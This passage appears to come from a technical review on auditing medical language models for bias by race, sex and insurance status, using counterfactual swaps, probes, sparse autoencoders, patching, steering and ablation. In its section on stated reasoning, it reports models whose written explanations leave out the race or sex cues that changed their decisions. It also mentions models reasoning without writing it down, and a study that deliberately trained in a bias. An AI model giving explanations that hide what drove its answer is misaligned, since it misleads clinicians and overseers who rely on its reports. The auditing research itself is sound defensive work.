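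The results also show that a probe depends strongly on its dataset. For white patients, indirect mentions led to words such as "Russia" and "Moscow" in all three models, because Russian was the most common language recorded for white patients in these notes. At a hospital with few Russian speakers, the same procedure would probably find different words. The notes included only three patients labelled Native American or Alaska Native, so Hu and colleagues couldn't train a clinical probe for that group.

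### Measuring the gap between encoding and use

Hu and colleagues also asked the models to guess patients' race from the indirect mentions. Llama labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian, and Qwen made the same mistake 27 times. The researchers suspected that neurons associated with Asian identity were responsible. In Qwen, these neurons were highly active during the errors, with an average activation of 5.85.

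But among patients whose race Qwen identified correctly, the same neurons averaged 6.04 for white patients and only 3.86 for Asian patients. So a high value didn't mean that the patient was Asian or that the model would say so. When the researchers altered two groups of neurons for Asian identity in Llama, the most active group had less influence on the answers than a less active one.

How strongly a model encodes a protected attribute is a poor guide to how much it relies on that attribute. As a simplified example, suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 within every group, and the model's logit difference is a weighted sum of its features.

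| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between Black and white patients | 2 | 0.2 |
| AUROC for race | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Change in logit difference per unit of the feature | 0 | 5 |
| Average racial effect on the logit difference | 0 | 1 |

Feature A predicts race very accurately but has no effect on the answer. Feature B barely separates the groups, yet it shifts the logit difference by 1 on average, enough to raise a 50 percent probability of "Yes" to 73 percent. An auditor who ranked features by AUROC would investigate A and ignore B. In real models, later layers also combine features in ways that a weighted sum can't describe, which makes it even harder to infer that a model uses race from the fact that its features encode it.

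The auditor can improve the ranking by checking whether a feature also predicts the model's answer among patients with similar clinical facts. This is still only a correlation, because the feature may occur alongside another that affects the answer. How easily people can interpret a feature is also a poor guide to its influence. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders and compared how well a language model could describe their features with how well the features controlled a model's output. The rank correlation was about 0.30, so the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better for control only about 65 percent of the time. The correlation disappeared among the features selected for their influence.

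### Features of models that read coded records

Some medical models read sequences of events, such as diagnoses, drugs and test results, instead of notes. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, applied the method to a model of this kind trained on MIMIC-IV. The model organised diseases differently from the standard diagnosis codes, and individual features appeared to match known syndromes.

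The researchers checked the features against held-out diagnoses, which gives stronger support than a plausible label. The study concerns clinical knowledge rather than bias, but its approach could matter for audits because coded records contain no names or tone of voice, so a proxy for race or insurance might be a pattern of missed tests or emergency visits. An auditor can check a suspected race or insurance feature against recorded race or insurance, as Ahsan and Wallace did for race using the AUROC.

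The researchers also report that the features are organised by prevalence. If common concepts are more likely to have their own feature, a small patient group might have none, so an auditor shouldn't take a missing feature as proof that the model ignores the group.

### Translating activations into text

Newer tools describe activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present one from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. One language model writes a description of an activation, and a second reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

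The descriptions can reveal what a model has inferred about a person, including gender and occupation. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as a native Russian speaker, well before the message mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They later found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. A medical model that guessed a patient's national origin from equally faint clues would be difficult to catch by swapping labels, because an auditor wouldn't know which words to swap.

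The descriptions also contain many false statements, and further training didn't reduce them. For instance, the tool described a text about Korean historical records by naming a source the text never mentioned. General themes were more often correct than details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. An auditor reading descriptions of the chest-pain case should therefore take repeated references to poverty more seriously than a single statement that the patient has Medicaid. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the tool to form hypotheses and other methods to verify them.

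Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a truthful description. Before the main training, the models learn from another model's guesses about what an activation contains. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced those guesses with implausible statements for Qwen2.5-7B. The resulting tool reconstructed activations almost as accurately as the normal version, although 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible.

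Simpler tools list words instead of writing sentences. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved method for reading the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. They ask readers to treat it as a preliminary result.

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was concentrating on near-term safety work instead of trying to explain models completely (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is a concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to improve and evaluate methods that monitor activations directly. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise scepticism about individual factual claims in the descriptions, so a hospital should treat a description that mentions race as a reason to run a test rather than as a finding.

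### Looking for insurance status

Neither Ahsan and Wallace nor Hu and colleagues looked for insurance status inside their models. The same procedure would work, because MIMIC records each patient's type of insurance, and Jiang and colleagues have shown that de-identified notes can reveal whether that insurance is public or private.

The choice of groups matters more for insurance status than for race. Most Americans aged 65 or over have Medicare, so a probe that separates Medicare from private insurance would mostly detect age. Medicare also covers many younger people with kidney failure, so a dialysis feature could look like an insurance feature. An auditor would do better to compare patients under 65 who have Medicaid with those who have private insurance, matching them on their main illnesses. Features that still separated the groups, such as ones for missed appointments or unstable housing,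 would then be candidates for a perturbation test.

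## Intervening on internal features to test whether they matter

A probe or a sparse autoencoder can show that a model's activations contain information about a patient's race. To find out whether the model's answer depends on that information, an auditor has to change the activations while the model processes a case and compare the result with the model's normal answer. The four usual methods are activation patching, steering, ablation and affine editing.

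### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. For the man with chest pain, the auditor runs the "Black" version and saves its activations. The auditor then runs the "white" version but overwrites its activations at one layer ℓ and one token *t*:

**h**<sub>ℓ,t</sub>(white) ← **h**<sub>ℓ,t</sub>(Black)

The later layers carry on from the altered activations. If *s* is the logit difference between "level 3" and "level 2", the share of the label's effect that the patch reproduces is

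share = (*s*<sub>patched</sub> − *s*<sub>white</sub>) / (*s*<sub>Black</sub> − *s*<sub>white</sub>)

If the white version scores 1.0, the Black version 1.5 and the patched run 1.4, the share is 80 percent. Repeating this for every layer and token shows where the label matters. The shares don't have to add up to 100 percent, because the same information can pass through several places in turn.

Inserting activations from any other prompt might change the answer, so the auditor also needs a control patch from a version of the prompt with an irrelevant word, such as "tall", in the same position. Patching in the opposite direction, from white to Black, should move the score back.

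### Sex in one layer, race in several

Ahsan and colleagues used patching to find where OLMo-7B-Instruct represents a patient's sex. They asked it for short invented case descriptions, or vignettes, of patients with diseases for which it nearly always describes a woman. They then took the activations for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male" and put them in place of those for part of the disease name. They scored each location by how far the patch raised the probability of "Male", as a share of the largest possible rise:

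rewrite score = [*p*<sub>after</sub> − *p*<sub>before</sub>] / [1 − *p*<sub>before</sub>]

Averaged over six diseases, the effect was concentrated at layer 18, at the last token of the disease name. Copying the activations there without scaling them didn't reliably change the patients' sex in full vignettes. When the researchers multiplied them by two or more, every vignette for sarcoidosis and multiple sclerosis described a man.

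Activations for the word "prostate", taken from a prompt about prostate cancer, had the same effect after scaling. Outside medicine, they changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and other workers. The model therefore seems to represent sex in much the same way whether the text states it or a disease implies it, so deleting "male" from a note about prostate cancer would not remove information about the patient's sex.

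In OLMo's output, 69 percent of sarcoidosis patients were Black, compared with about 38 percent of real patients, and 74 percent of hepatitis B patients were Asian, compared with about 21 percent. Patches at layer 4 and at layers 18 to 20 affected the patient's race, but no single layer controlled it as well as layer 18 controlled sex. Patching several neighbouring layers together worked better than patching one. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, advises against assuming that a model has one "bias module". An auditor who patches a single layer is more likely to underestimate the role of race than that of sex.

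### Checking that the text survives

An intervention can change an answer simply by damaging the model. The usual check is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) Σ ln P(token<sub>i</sub> | earlier tokens)]

Here *N* is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Ahsan and colleagues used a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to compute the vignettes' perplexity, because OLMo would probably assign high probability to its own text. Perplexity barely changed after patching. For comparison, they deliberately damaged OLMo by patching half the prompt's tokens in seven layers and amplifying the activations twentyfold, which produced an average perplexity of 15.54.

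One of the damaged vignettes was still grammatical, but it stated that depression is not a feature of multiple sclerosis and then switched to the patient's own voice. A fluent clinical error may not raise perplexity, so an auditor should also check the altered model's accuracy on cases with known answers and count its unusable replies.

### Depression risk after patching

In the second half of the paper, Ahsan and colleagues gave OLMo 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, none of which mentioned depression, and asked whether each patient was at risk of depression. To test the effect of sex, they first replaced words such as "she" and "Mrs." with "patient", then assigned a sex by patching doubled activations into the last token of the prompt at layer 18. For race, they used layer 20. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, in how often OLMo answered that the patient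 was at risk.

| Comparison | Assigned by patching | Stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Female minus male | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Black minus white | 8.25 | 4.3 |

For sex, the two methods agree closely, which suggests that the patch acts much like stating the patient's sex in the prompt. For race, the patched difference is almost twice as large. OLMo might respond more cautiously when the prompt states race, or doubling the activations might exaggerate the effect. The patched figure is also imprecise, since it averages four wordings of the question with a spread of 5.8 points either way, while the figure for stated labels comes from only one wording. Repeating the patch at several strengths would help distinguish these explanations.

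To check whether the patches had assigned the intended attribute, the researchers prompted the model to state it. Its answers matched the intended sex about 95 percent of the time and the intended race about 78 percent, and were never the opposite one.

They also had OLMo list possible diagnoses for two teaching cases. The rank of the correct diagnosis differed by 0.24 places between men and women and by 0.08 places between Black and white patients. Both differences were statistically significant, but each comes from 500 answers about a single case, so neither shows a general pattern.

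### Steering

Steering pushes the activations in a chosen direction instead of copying them:

**h**′ = **h** + α**d**

The direction **d** might be the average activations for Black patients minus those for white patients, and α sets the steering strength. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) applies this method to credit decisions. It compares how often steering towards each group flips the model's decisions, because these rates might differ even when its ordinary decisions look equal.

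With a sparse autoencoder, an auditor can strengthen a single internal feature. Ahsan and Wallace added a fraction of the largest feature value for that input, *z*<sub>max</sub>, to the race feature *z*<sub>r</sub>:

*z*<sub>r</sub>′ = *z*<sub>r</sub> + α*z*<sub>max</sub>

The researchers gave two Gemma-2 models 500 hospital summaries and asked whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Strengthening the "Black" feature raised the share of "Yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the 2-billion-parameter model and by 80 points in the 9-billion-parameter model. Strengthening a "white" feature lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 points in the larger one.

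These results are strong evidence that the feature can change the model's answer, but they overstate how much a patient's race would matter in ordinary use. Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength on 100 other summaries by maximising the share of "Yes" answers divided by perplexity. This favours a strength that makes the model call many patients belligerent while keeping its text readable. The "white" features also came from later layers, so they are not a closely matched control.

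The models also had to state the patient's race before answering, which complicates the interpretation. After steering, the smaller model always wrote that the patient was Black, and the larger one did so 78 percent of the time. Part of the effect on their answers may have come from this written statement. An auditor could test this by inserting "Race: African American" at the start of an unsteered model's answer.

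### Ablation

Ablation removes a feature's contribution. If **d**<sub>r</sub> is the direction that the decoder assigns to the race feature, then

**h**′ = **h** − *z*<sub>r</sub>**d**<sub>r</sub>

Removing a feature tests reliance more directly than steering does, because it removes only what the case itself activated. The control is to remove an unrelated feature that is equally active. If the auditor rebuilds the activations from the autoencoder instead of subtracting the feature from the original activations, the baseline has to be a run with rebuilt activations and no feature removed. Otherwise, reconstruction errors could look like an effect of race.

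Ahsan and Wallace first tried ablation on invented vignettes and compared it with telling the model to avoid stereotyped demographics. The table gives the share of vignettes with a Black patient.

| Condition | No change | Anti-bias prompt | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation worked better than the prompt every time. But the task required the model to write down a race, so a feature for the term "African-American" might control whether the model writes that term without affecting any clinical judgement.

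The researchers then inserted a Black or a white label into real hospital summaries and asked about the patient's risk of the same three conditions. They also used the Q-Pain cases to ask whether the patient should receive pain relief. Swapping the label significantly shifted the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" in all five tests. Next, they ablated all the race-related features they had found.

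| Task and model size | Black–white gap before ablation | Change in the yes–no score | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse, 2B | 0.15 | 0.8% | None |
| Gestational hypertension, 2B | 0.18 | 1.1% | 0.03 |
| Uterine fibroids, 9B | 0.51 | 2.9% | 0.05 |
| Pain relief, 2B | 0.17 | 0.01% | None |
| Pain relief, 9B | −0.20 | 0.3% | None |

The second-to-last column gives the change in the yes–no score, 1 − *s*<sub>ablated</sub>/*s*<sub>original</sub>, where *s* is the logit difference for one version of a case. The last column gives the change in the gap between versions. Suppose the score is 10.0 with the Black label and 9.5 with the white label, and ablation lowers the first to 9.5. The gap disappears, but neither score changes by more than 5 percent. If ablation instead lowered both scores by 5, they would change by about half and the gap would stay the same. A change of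 under 3 percent in the score therefore doesn't show that ablation failed to reduce bias. The last column shows that ablation did little to reduce it, because the gap fell by only about a tenth for fibroids and a sixth for gestational hypertension, and not at all in the other three tests.

Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tests. In the cocaine test, this instruction overcorrected and shifted the model towards "Yes" for white patients. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is harder to separate from clinical concepts in realistic notes than in one-line vignettes. If so, removing all information about race would also remove medical information.

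### Affine editing

Ablation can push activations far outside their normal range. Affine editing avoids this by moving them to a neutral point between two groups. If **u** is a direction of length 1 that separates the groups and *b* is the midpoint of their average positions along it, each set of activations **v** becomes

**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**

Suppose text about white people averages 54 along this direction and text about Black people averages 50. Affine editing sets every value to 52, which removes the difference, and later layers often receive values like 52. Setting every value to zero would also remove the difference but might disable the model. The controls are to edit an unrelated direction in the same way and to check that the model's overall decisions and abilities remain intact.

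In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested the method on hiring. They gave models real résumés with different names and asked whether to interview each candidate. The models showed almost no bias when given a simple prompt that warned against discrimination. They then added details such as the employer's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. With these additions, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The bias persisted after they removed language about diversity from one company's description.

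College names acted as proxies for race. On résumés without candidates' names, the researchers added membership of an alumni group from either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse. A college also signals prestige and other things, but editing a race direction derived from a separate set of invented cases greatly reduced the difference. This supports race as at least part of the explanation.

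The researchers edited race and sex at every token and every layer of four open models. This reduced the bias to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually below 1. Average acceptance rates in the settings without bias changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, fell by less than half a point for two of the models but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two versions of Gemma-3. Simply zeroing the directions had left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, possibly because their activations are unusually large.

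### Why the hiring result may not carry over to medicine

An employer has no legitimate use for a candidate's race or sex, but a doctor needs to know whether a patient with abdominal pain could be pregnant. Editing sex out of every layer of a medical model might stop it from ordering a pregnancy test for such a patient, yet barely change its score on a general knowledge test. If 2 percent of the questions depended on sex and the model began to fail half of them, its score would fall by only one point.

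Medical notes also contain proxies that résumés don't, such as diagnoses and a nurse's description of the family. Karvonen and Marks cite earlier work by Nguyen and Tan, who cut bias by about half by removing race information from two smaller models, but the method generalised poorly to differently worded prompts.

Affine editing might still work on clinical notes despite the weak results from Ahsan and Wallace. They removed selected features from one layer, and then from five with no improvement, whereas Karvonen and Marks edited a direction in every layer. The two studies also differed in subject matter, so either difference could explain the contrast in results. A fair test would apply affine editing to clinical cases, including some in which sex should matter. To pass, the edited model would have to lose its bias in chest pain cases but still order pregnancy tests.

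The same caution applies to the success of prompting in the clinical tasks. In the hiring study, anti-bias prompts worked until the researchers added realistic context, and a hospital's full prompt may contain a lot of it.

### Suppressing spurious features during training

Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning (CAST) removes unwanted features while a clinical model is learning its task. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, developed it to stop models from relying on formatting and on the placeholders that de-identification leaves in notes. They tested it on models that predict death within 30 days of hospital discharge.

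A language model labelled each feature of a sparse autoencoder three times, and Mu and Chen suppressed a feature only if all three labels called it an artefact. If *A* is the set of suppressed features, then

**h**′ = **h** − Σ<sub>j∈A</sub> *z*<sub>j</sub>**d**<sub>j</sub>

This leaves everything else in the activations unchanged, including whatever the autoencoder can't reconstruct. The researchers then trained the later layers on the altered activations.

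In one version of ClinicalBERT, the AUROC rose from 0.832 with ordinary training to 0.858. As a control, blocking the same number of features related to mortality made predictions worse, which shows that the choice of features mattered. The benefit varied, and some versions of a second model, Clinical-Longformer, had slightly lower AUROCs. Deleting the artefacts from the text before training raised the same ClinicalBERT model's AUROC to 0.855, but helped less consistently elsewhere.

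CAST has not been shown to reduce bias by race, sex or insurance status. The labelling scheme included a "demographic" category, but Mu and Chen suppressed only formatting and de-identification features. They warn that the suppressed features may carry information correlated with patient groups, and they call for testing by subgroup before clinical use. All the notes came from one hospital. Someone who adapted CAST to suppress race would have to check whether the later layers had learned during training to recover it from proxies.

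One part of the method is useful for audits already. Removing thousands of features one at a time is slow, so Mu and Chen estimate each feature's effect from the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as the activations change:

effect of feature *j* ≈ Σ<sub>t</sub> *z*<sub>t,j</sub> (∇<sub>t</sub>*s* · **d**<sub>j</sub>)

Here *s* is the model's score, and the sum runs over the tokens *t*. On 30 notes, the shortcut's ranking correlated at 0.976 with the ranking from full ablation, but its estimated effect sizes were off by 38 percent on average. An auditor can therefore use the shortcut to choose candidates but should run the full ablation before reporting an effect.

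### When an intervention exaggerates reliance

Steering a feature beyond any value it reaches in practice is a common cause of false positives. Suppose the race feature never exceeds 9 in real notes. Raising it to 9 might change the logit difference by 0.1, while raising it to 40 changes it by 3. The larger change is a real effect on the model, but no patient's note would produce it. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* uses strengths of 5 to 40 times the average difference between the groups. An effect that appears only at such strengths is weak evidence about ordinary decisions.

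An auditor can avoid steering a feature too strongly by recording its values in notes that state the patient's race and staying within that range. Plotting the effect against the steering strength shows whether the effect appears gradually or only once the model starts to break down. Steering by the same amount in a random direction shows how much any disturbance of that size would change the answer.

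Hu and colleagues forced selected neurons to strongly negative values while models guessed patients' race from indirect mentions. With a multiplier of 5, Qwen2.5-7B corrected all the targeted errors, most of which involved labelling white patients as Asian. With a multiplier of 20, the model broke down and answered "Unknown" 63 percent of the time.

Even the success at 5 needs a further control. Suppressing "Asian" for patients whom the model has wrongly labelled Asian will tend to produce correct answers, because only two other options remain. Making the same change for patients who are Asian would show how often it introduces errors.

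Steering with a feature that responds to several concepts can also mislead. The "Black" feature in the Gemma models also responds to cocaine use, so strengthening it might make the model treat the patient as a drug user, and that alone could raise the predicted risk of belligerence. An auditor can check for this by asking the steered model whether the patient uses drugs, or by steering with a feature more specific to race.

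### When an intervention misses reliance

Ablation can also miss real reliance. The auditor may have removed the wrong features, since those that best predict race may not be the ones that affect the answer. The autoencoder may have failed to capture the relevant information. Or the model may hold the same information in more than one place. If either of two features is enough to change a triage level, removing only one has no effect, so the auditor would have to remove both to detect the reliance.

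Hu and colleagues found signs of such redundancy. Altering neurons tied to explicit racial terms eliminated each model's most common error among the targeted patients, but altering neurons tied to indirect cues, such as countries and languages, only reduced it. The researchers suggest that other parts of the network may have compensated.

The best protection against misreading an ablation result is to first swap the race label in the text and check whether the model's score changes. In Ahsan and Wallace's clinical tests, the swap changed the score significantly, so the models were relying on the label. When ablation left the gap almost intact, the reasonable conclusion was that the effect depended on something the researchers hadn't removed. Without the swap, they could have mistaken the same result for evidence that the models ignored race.

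An auditor can also train a new probe on the activations after ablation. If the probe still predicts race well, the ablation left that information in place, so an unchanged answer is little evidence that the model doesn't rely on race. If the probe no longer predicts race well, an unchanged answer is stronger evidence, although a simple probe can miss information that later layers can use.

### Stated reasoning as evidence

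A model's explanation may leave out what changed its answer. Ahsan and Wallace changed models' answers by strengthening a race feature, then searched the explanations for words such as "African", "Black" and "racial" and found none. In one example, the smaller model first wrote that the patient was African American, as the prompt required. It then justified its "Yes" by citing stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition.

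Karvonen and Marks found the same in hiring. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or sex changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either attribute. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o also found no mention of either in three other models' explanations in settings where their decisions were biased.

The largest collection of explanations comes from *Disparity Laundering*. Wang and colleagues reran their teams with two models, Qwen3 and Mistral, and required every agent to give a reason at every stage. The final triage level differed between the Black and white versions in 62 of 720 pairs of runs. None of the 1,983 reasons given for those decisions mentioned race.

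Race or another demographic term came up only 12 times in all 23,021 reasons. Four of these mentions repeated the description of the patient, and eight cited race as a risk factor for disease. At that rate, the 1,983 reasons given when the models' decisions differed would be expected to contain about one mention, so finding none doesn't show that the models mentioned demographics less often in those cases. The models mentioned race so rarely that their explanations are nearly useless for detecting its influence.

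A keyword search for racial terms can miss "AA", "Haitian" or a remark about an interpreter, and a broader list produces false matches, such as "white blood cell". Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by also searching for words such as "background", "community" and "cultural", but found only clinical uses, such as laboratory cultures. They also read 100 of the reasons and found only clinical reasoning.

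A model may weigh the same facts differently when only the patient's race changes. For the man with chest pain, it might justify level 2 for the white version by citing his high blood pressure, and level 3 for the Black version by citing his normal oxygen saturation. Both facts are in the case and both explanations sound reasonable, so an auditor would notice the change only by reading the two side by side, not by using a longer list or reading each explanation carefully on its own.

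## Choosing and combining methods when results conflict

A model's explanation rarely reveals what changed its answer, so an auditor has to rely on tests, and the tests can disagree. Which tests to run depends on what the auditor can access and needs to claim. For example, a developer with the model's weights but no patient records can study the mechanism, but can't claim that the model misses sick patients at the same rate in every group. If the auditor's access doesn't support a claim, the auditor should make a narrower one.

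| | Counterfactual perturbation | Comparison of patient groups | Internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Prompts and answers | Prompts, answers and patient records | The model's weights |
| Data | Cases with fixed clinical facts | Representative patients with known attributes and outcomes | Notes for finding features and swapped cases for testing them |
| Main cost | Repeated runs | Collecting and checking outcomes | Specialist staff and computing |
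| Claim it supports | This cue changes this decision | Decisions or errors differ between these groups | Altering this part of the model changes the answer |
| Main false positive | Chance, or an edit that changed more than the cue | A real difference in illness | An intervention stronger than anything real notes produce |
| Main false negative | A proxy that nobody swapped | Opposite effects that cancel, or a biased record of who was ill | The same information held elsewhere in the model |

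An auditor who can use all three methods should usually start with the swap, because it takes the fewest resources. Ten runs of one version of 16 cases took Bellibatlu and colleagues 800 model calls. Comparing outcomes across groups can then catch proxies that the swap missed. Examining internal features is most useful after that, to explain a difference or look for new cues to swap. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach, linking a disparity in outputs to features and then testing the link with interventions.

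### A swap changes answers but ablation does not

If a well-controlled swap changes the model's answers, a failed ablation means only that the auditor hasn't found the responsible part of the model. Ahsan and Wallace found a clear racial effect that their ablations barely reduced. They point out that if race is at all entangled with clinical concepts, this would undermine the tool's purpose, because someone would again have to judge whether each clinical feature stood in for race.

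The autoencoder may also have missed the information. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, pushing a model's activations from the average for white names towards the average for Black names changed the model's mortgage decisions. Yet sparse autoencoders at four layers produced no feature related to race. The researchers suggest that the information about race was spread over many features, or that autoencoders with 16,000 features were too small to isolate it.

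The next test is to patch whole activations instead of removing selected features. Patching the label's position before the first layer must reproduce the entire effect, because it is equivalent to changing the word. Patching later layers and tokens then shows where to look for features.

Each intervention also needs a baseline from the same session. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of errors by medical language models, reports baseline accuracy between 64.0 and 67.4 percent across runs. An ablation that appears to change accuracy by two points relative to a baseline from a different session might have had no effect.

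### Groups differ but swaps do nothing

Chance is the easiest explanation to check. *FairLogue* (2026), a toolkit for clinical models, randomly reassigns patients to groups and recalculates the disparity to show how large a gap can arise by chance. Suppose a model misses 30 percent of cases in one group and 22 percent in another. If 12 of 100 random reassignments produce a gap of at least eight points, the auditor needs more patients before looking for a cause. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue* (2026) applied the toolkit to data from All of Us, a large American research programme, and found that most observed differences were comparable to those produced by random reassignment.

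A gap between groups that is too large for chance could reflect a difference in illness, the model's use of a proxy, or biased records of who was ill. *KAISEN* (2026) proposes a way to tell proxy use from faulty records. It measures how much the predictions for a group change when the group's proxy features are replaced with values from a reference group, and how much larger the model's errors are in that group than in other groups. Because changing a proxy can alter a prediction for legitimate clinical reasons, it takes the same two measurements in a matched control with no disparity and subtracts them from the group's. If the remaining proxy effect is large enough relative to the remaining error, the method attributes the gap to the model, and otherwise to noisy labels.

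A hospital can't apply this rule directly, because it has no otherwise identical set of patients without the disparity. The rule also identifies only one cause, although a model can both use a proxy and learn from faulty records. A hospital can still adapt the rule's two measurements by changing the suspected proxies in otherwise identical notes and, separately, having clinicians who can't see the patient's group check a sample of the recorded outcomes.

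### An internal feature is active but outputs do not move

The mortgage study is a clear example of conflicting results. Researchers gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was associated with Black or white Americans. The model approved 27.1 percent of the Black-named applications and 27.3 percent of the white-named ones. Its decisions differed in 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the Black name. But the difference between the two sets of activations grew until the second-to-last layer. When the researchers shifted the middle-layer activations of 32 approved white-named applications strongly towards the Black-named average, almost all became denials.

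They conclude that testing outputs isn't enough, and their best evidence comes from changing the prompt. They used another model to search for instructions that would lower approvals for applicants with Black names without asking for racial bias. The four most effective prompts produced approval gaps of about 2 to 28 percentage points on new applications. Some explicitly told the model to consider names, which invited the bias, but a hospital could make a similar mistake by accident when editing its prompt.

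The steering evidence is weaker. As a control, the researchers steered with the average difference between names of the same race, which had much less effect. But that difference was also much smaller, and they multiplied it by the same strengths, so the control changed the model's activations less. They also made the model stop treating applicants even-handedly by training fewer than 6,000 of its parameters, but they trained it specifically to reject Black-named applicants. This shows that a bias is easy to add, but not that the model already had a hidden one.

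An auditor who finds an active feature but unchanged answers should check the logit difference on borderline cases, using the hospital's own prompt, and then ablate the feature. Neurons found on one task may not affect another. Hu and colleagues, for example, found theirs while models guessed patients' race, and did not test whether the same neurons affect diagnosis or treatment. If these tests show no effect on the answer, the auditor should report that the model encodes the attribute and that the tests found no reliance on it.

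### Accuracy is equal but care differs

A model can give two groups different care without making any error. If a doctor could defend either a stronger or a weaker painkiller, a model that always chose the weaker one for Medicaid patients would be correct every time. Bellibatlu and colleagues define a within-range flip rate, which counts changes only among pairs where both actions are acceptable. This measure excludes the most serious cases, in which the label pushes a decision outside the acceptable range, so an auditor also has to report the overall difference.

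*AgentFairBench* (2026) distinguishes tests of how accurately a model answers questions from tests of how it acts. It uses both the flip rate and the average size of the change in score, because earlier research found that neither makes the other redundant. If a hospital treats any priority score above 7 as urgent and a model lowers every Medicaid patient's score from 7.4 to 7.1, no decision flips, but those patients may move down the queue.

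The model's explanation can also differ. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) swaps names and compares how models justify their decisions. A doctor might act on a confident recommendation and question a hesitant one, even if both are for referral. The next test is therefore to compare everything staff might act on, including urgency, tests, drug strength, follow-up and wording, and then check what staff did.

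### Internal and behavioural scores on the same models

An internal score that reliably predicted behaviour would save auditors from collecting test cases. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) proposes an internal score called BiasLens, which measures whether a target concept, such as surgery, is more closely aligned with one of two reference concepts, such as public and private insurance.

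For each concept, GPT-4o writes 150 short sentences. A classifier at each layer learns to distinguish their activations from those of random web text, which gives the concept a direction. The software runs the model on one prompt and pushes the activations in that direction until each classifier is 99.9 percent confident that the concept is present. A sparse autoencoder converts the final layer's activations into features before and after the push. The difference between the two lists, after scaling, is the concept's vector **c**. The score is

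score = |cos(**c**<sub>surgery</sub>, **c**<sub>public</sub>) − cos(**c**<sub>surgery</sub>, **c**<sub>private</sub>)|

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the cosines were 0.50 and 0.39, the score would be 0.11.

Gao and colleagues report correlations above 0.85 with behavioural tests, but only 4 of their 12 main comparisons reach that level. For each of three models, they ranked six concepts from Yelp and film reviews, such as food and acting, using BiasLens and four measures of how the model judged sentiment. The correlations ranged from 1.00 to −0.94, both on Llama 3.1 8B. With only six concepts, a correlation must reach about 0.89 in either direction to be statistically significant, so most of these results are inconclusive. For one measure on Gemma 2 2B, the text gives 0.43 but the table gives 0.14, which is also the value calculated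 from the published scores.

The medical results weren't tested against the model's behaviour. On Gemma 2 2B, the contrast between public and private insurance scored 0.113 for surgery, compared with 0.085 for sex and 0.030 for race. The researchers conclude that insurance status can bias diagnoses, but they didn't compare the model's diagnoses of patients with different insurance. The score also has no direction, so it doesn't show which kind of insurance is more closely associated with surgery. Part of the association may be accurate, since Medicare mostly covers older people, who have more operations.

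BiasLens gave the contrast between white and Black patients a score of only 0.0008 for pain, the lowest in its medical table. But Ahsan and Wallace found that a race label significantly changed the logit difference for pain relief in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The two versions may behave differently, but a hospital that used BiasLens to decide what to test might have failed to test for a real effect.

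Agreement on reviews may also not carry over to medicine for other reasons. Judging sentiment is simple, whereas a referral depends on many facts in a patient's note, and BiasLens doesn't process the note. It also uses only one prompt for each setting, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge could make the results vary. Because generating the sentences and training the classifiers takes under ten minutes, BiasLens is a reasonable way to look for associations to test, but not to rule any out.

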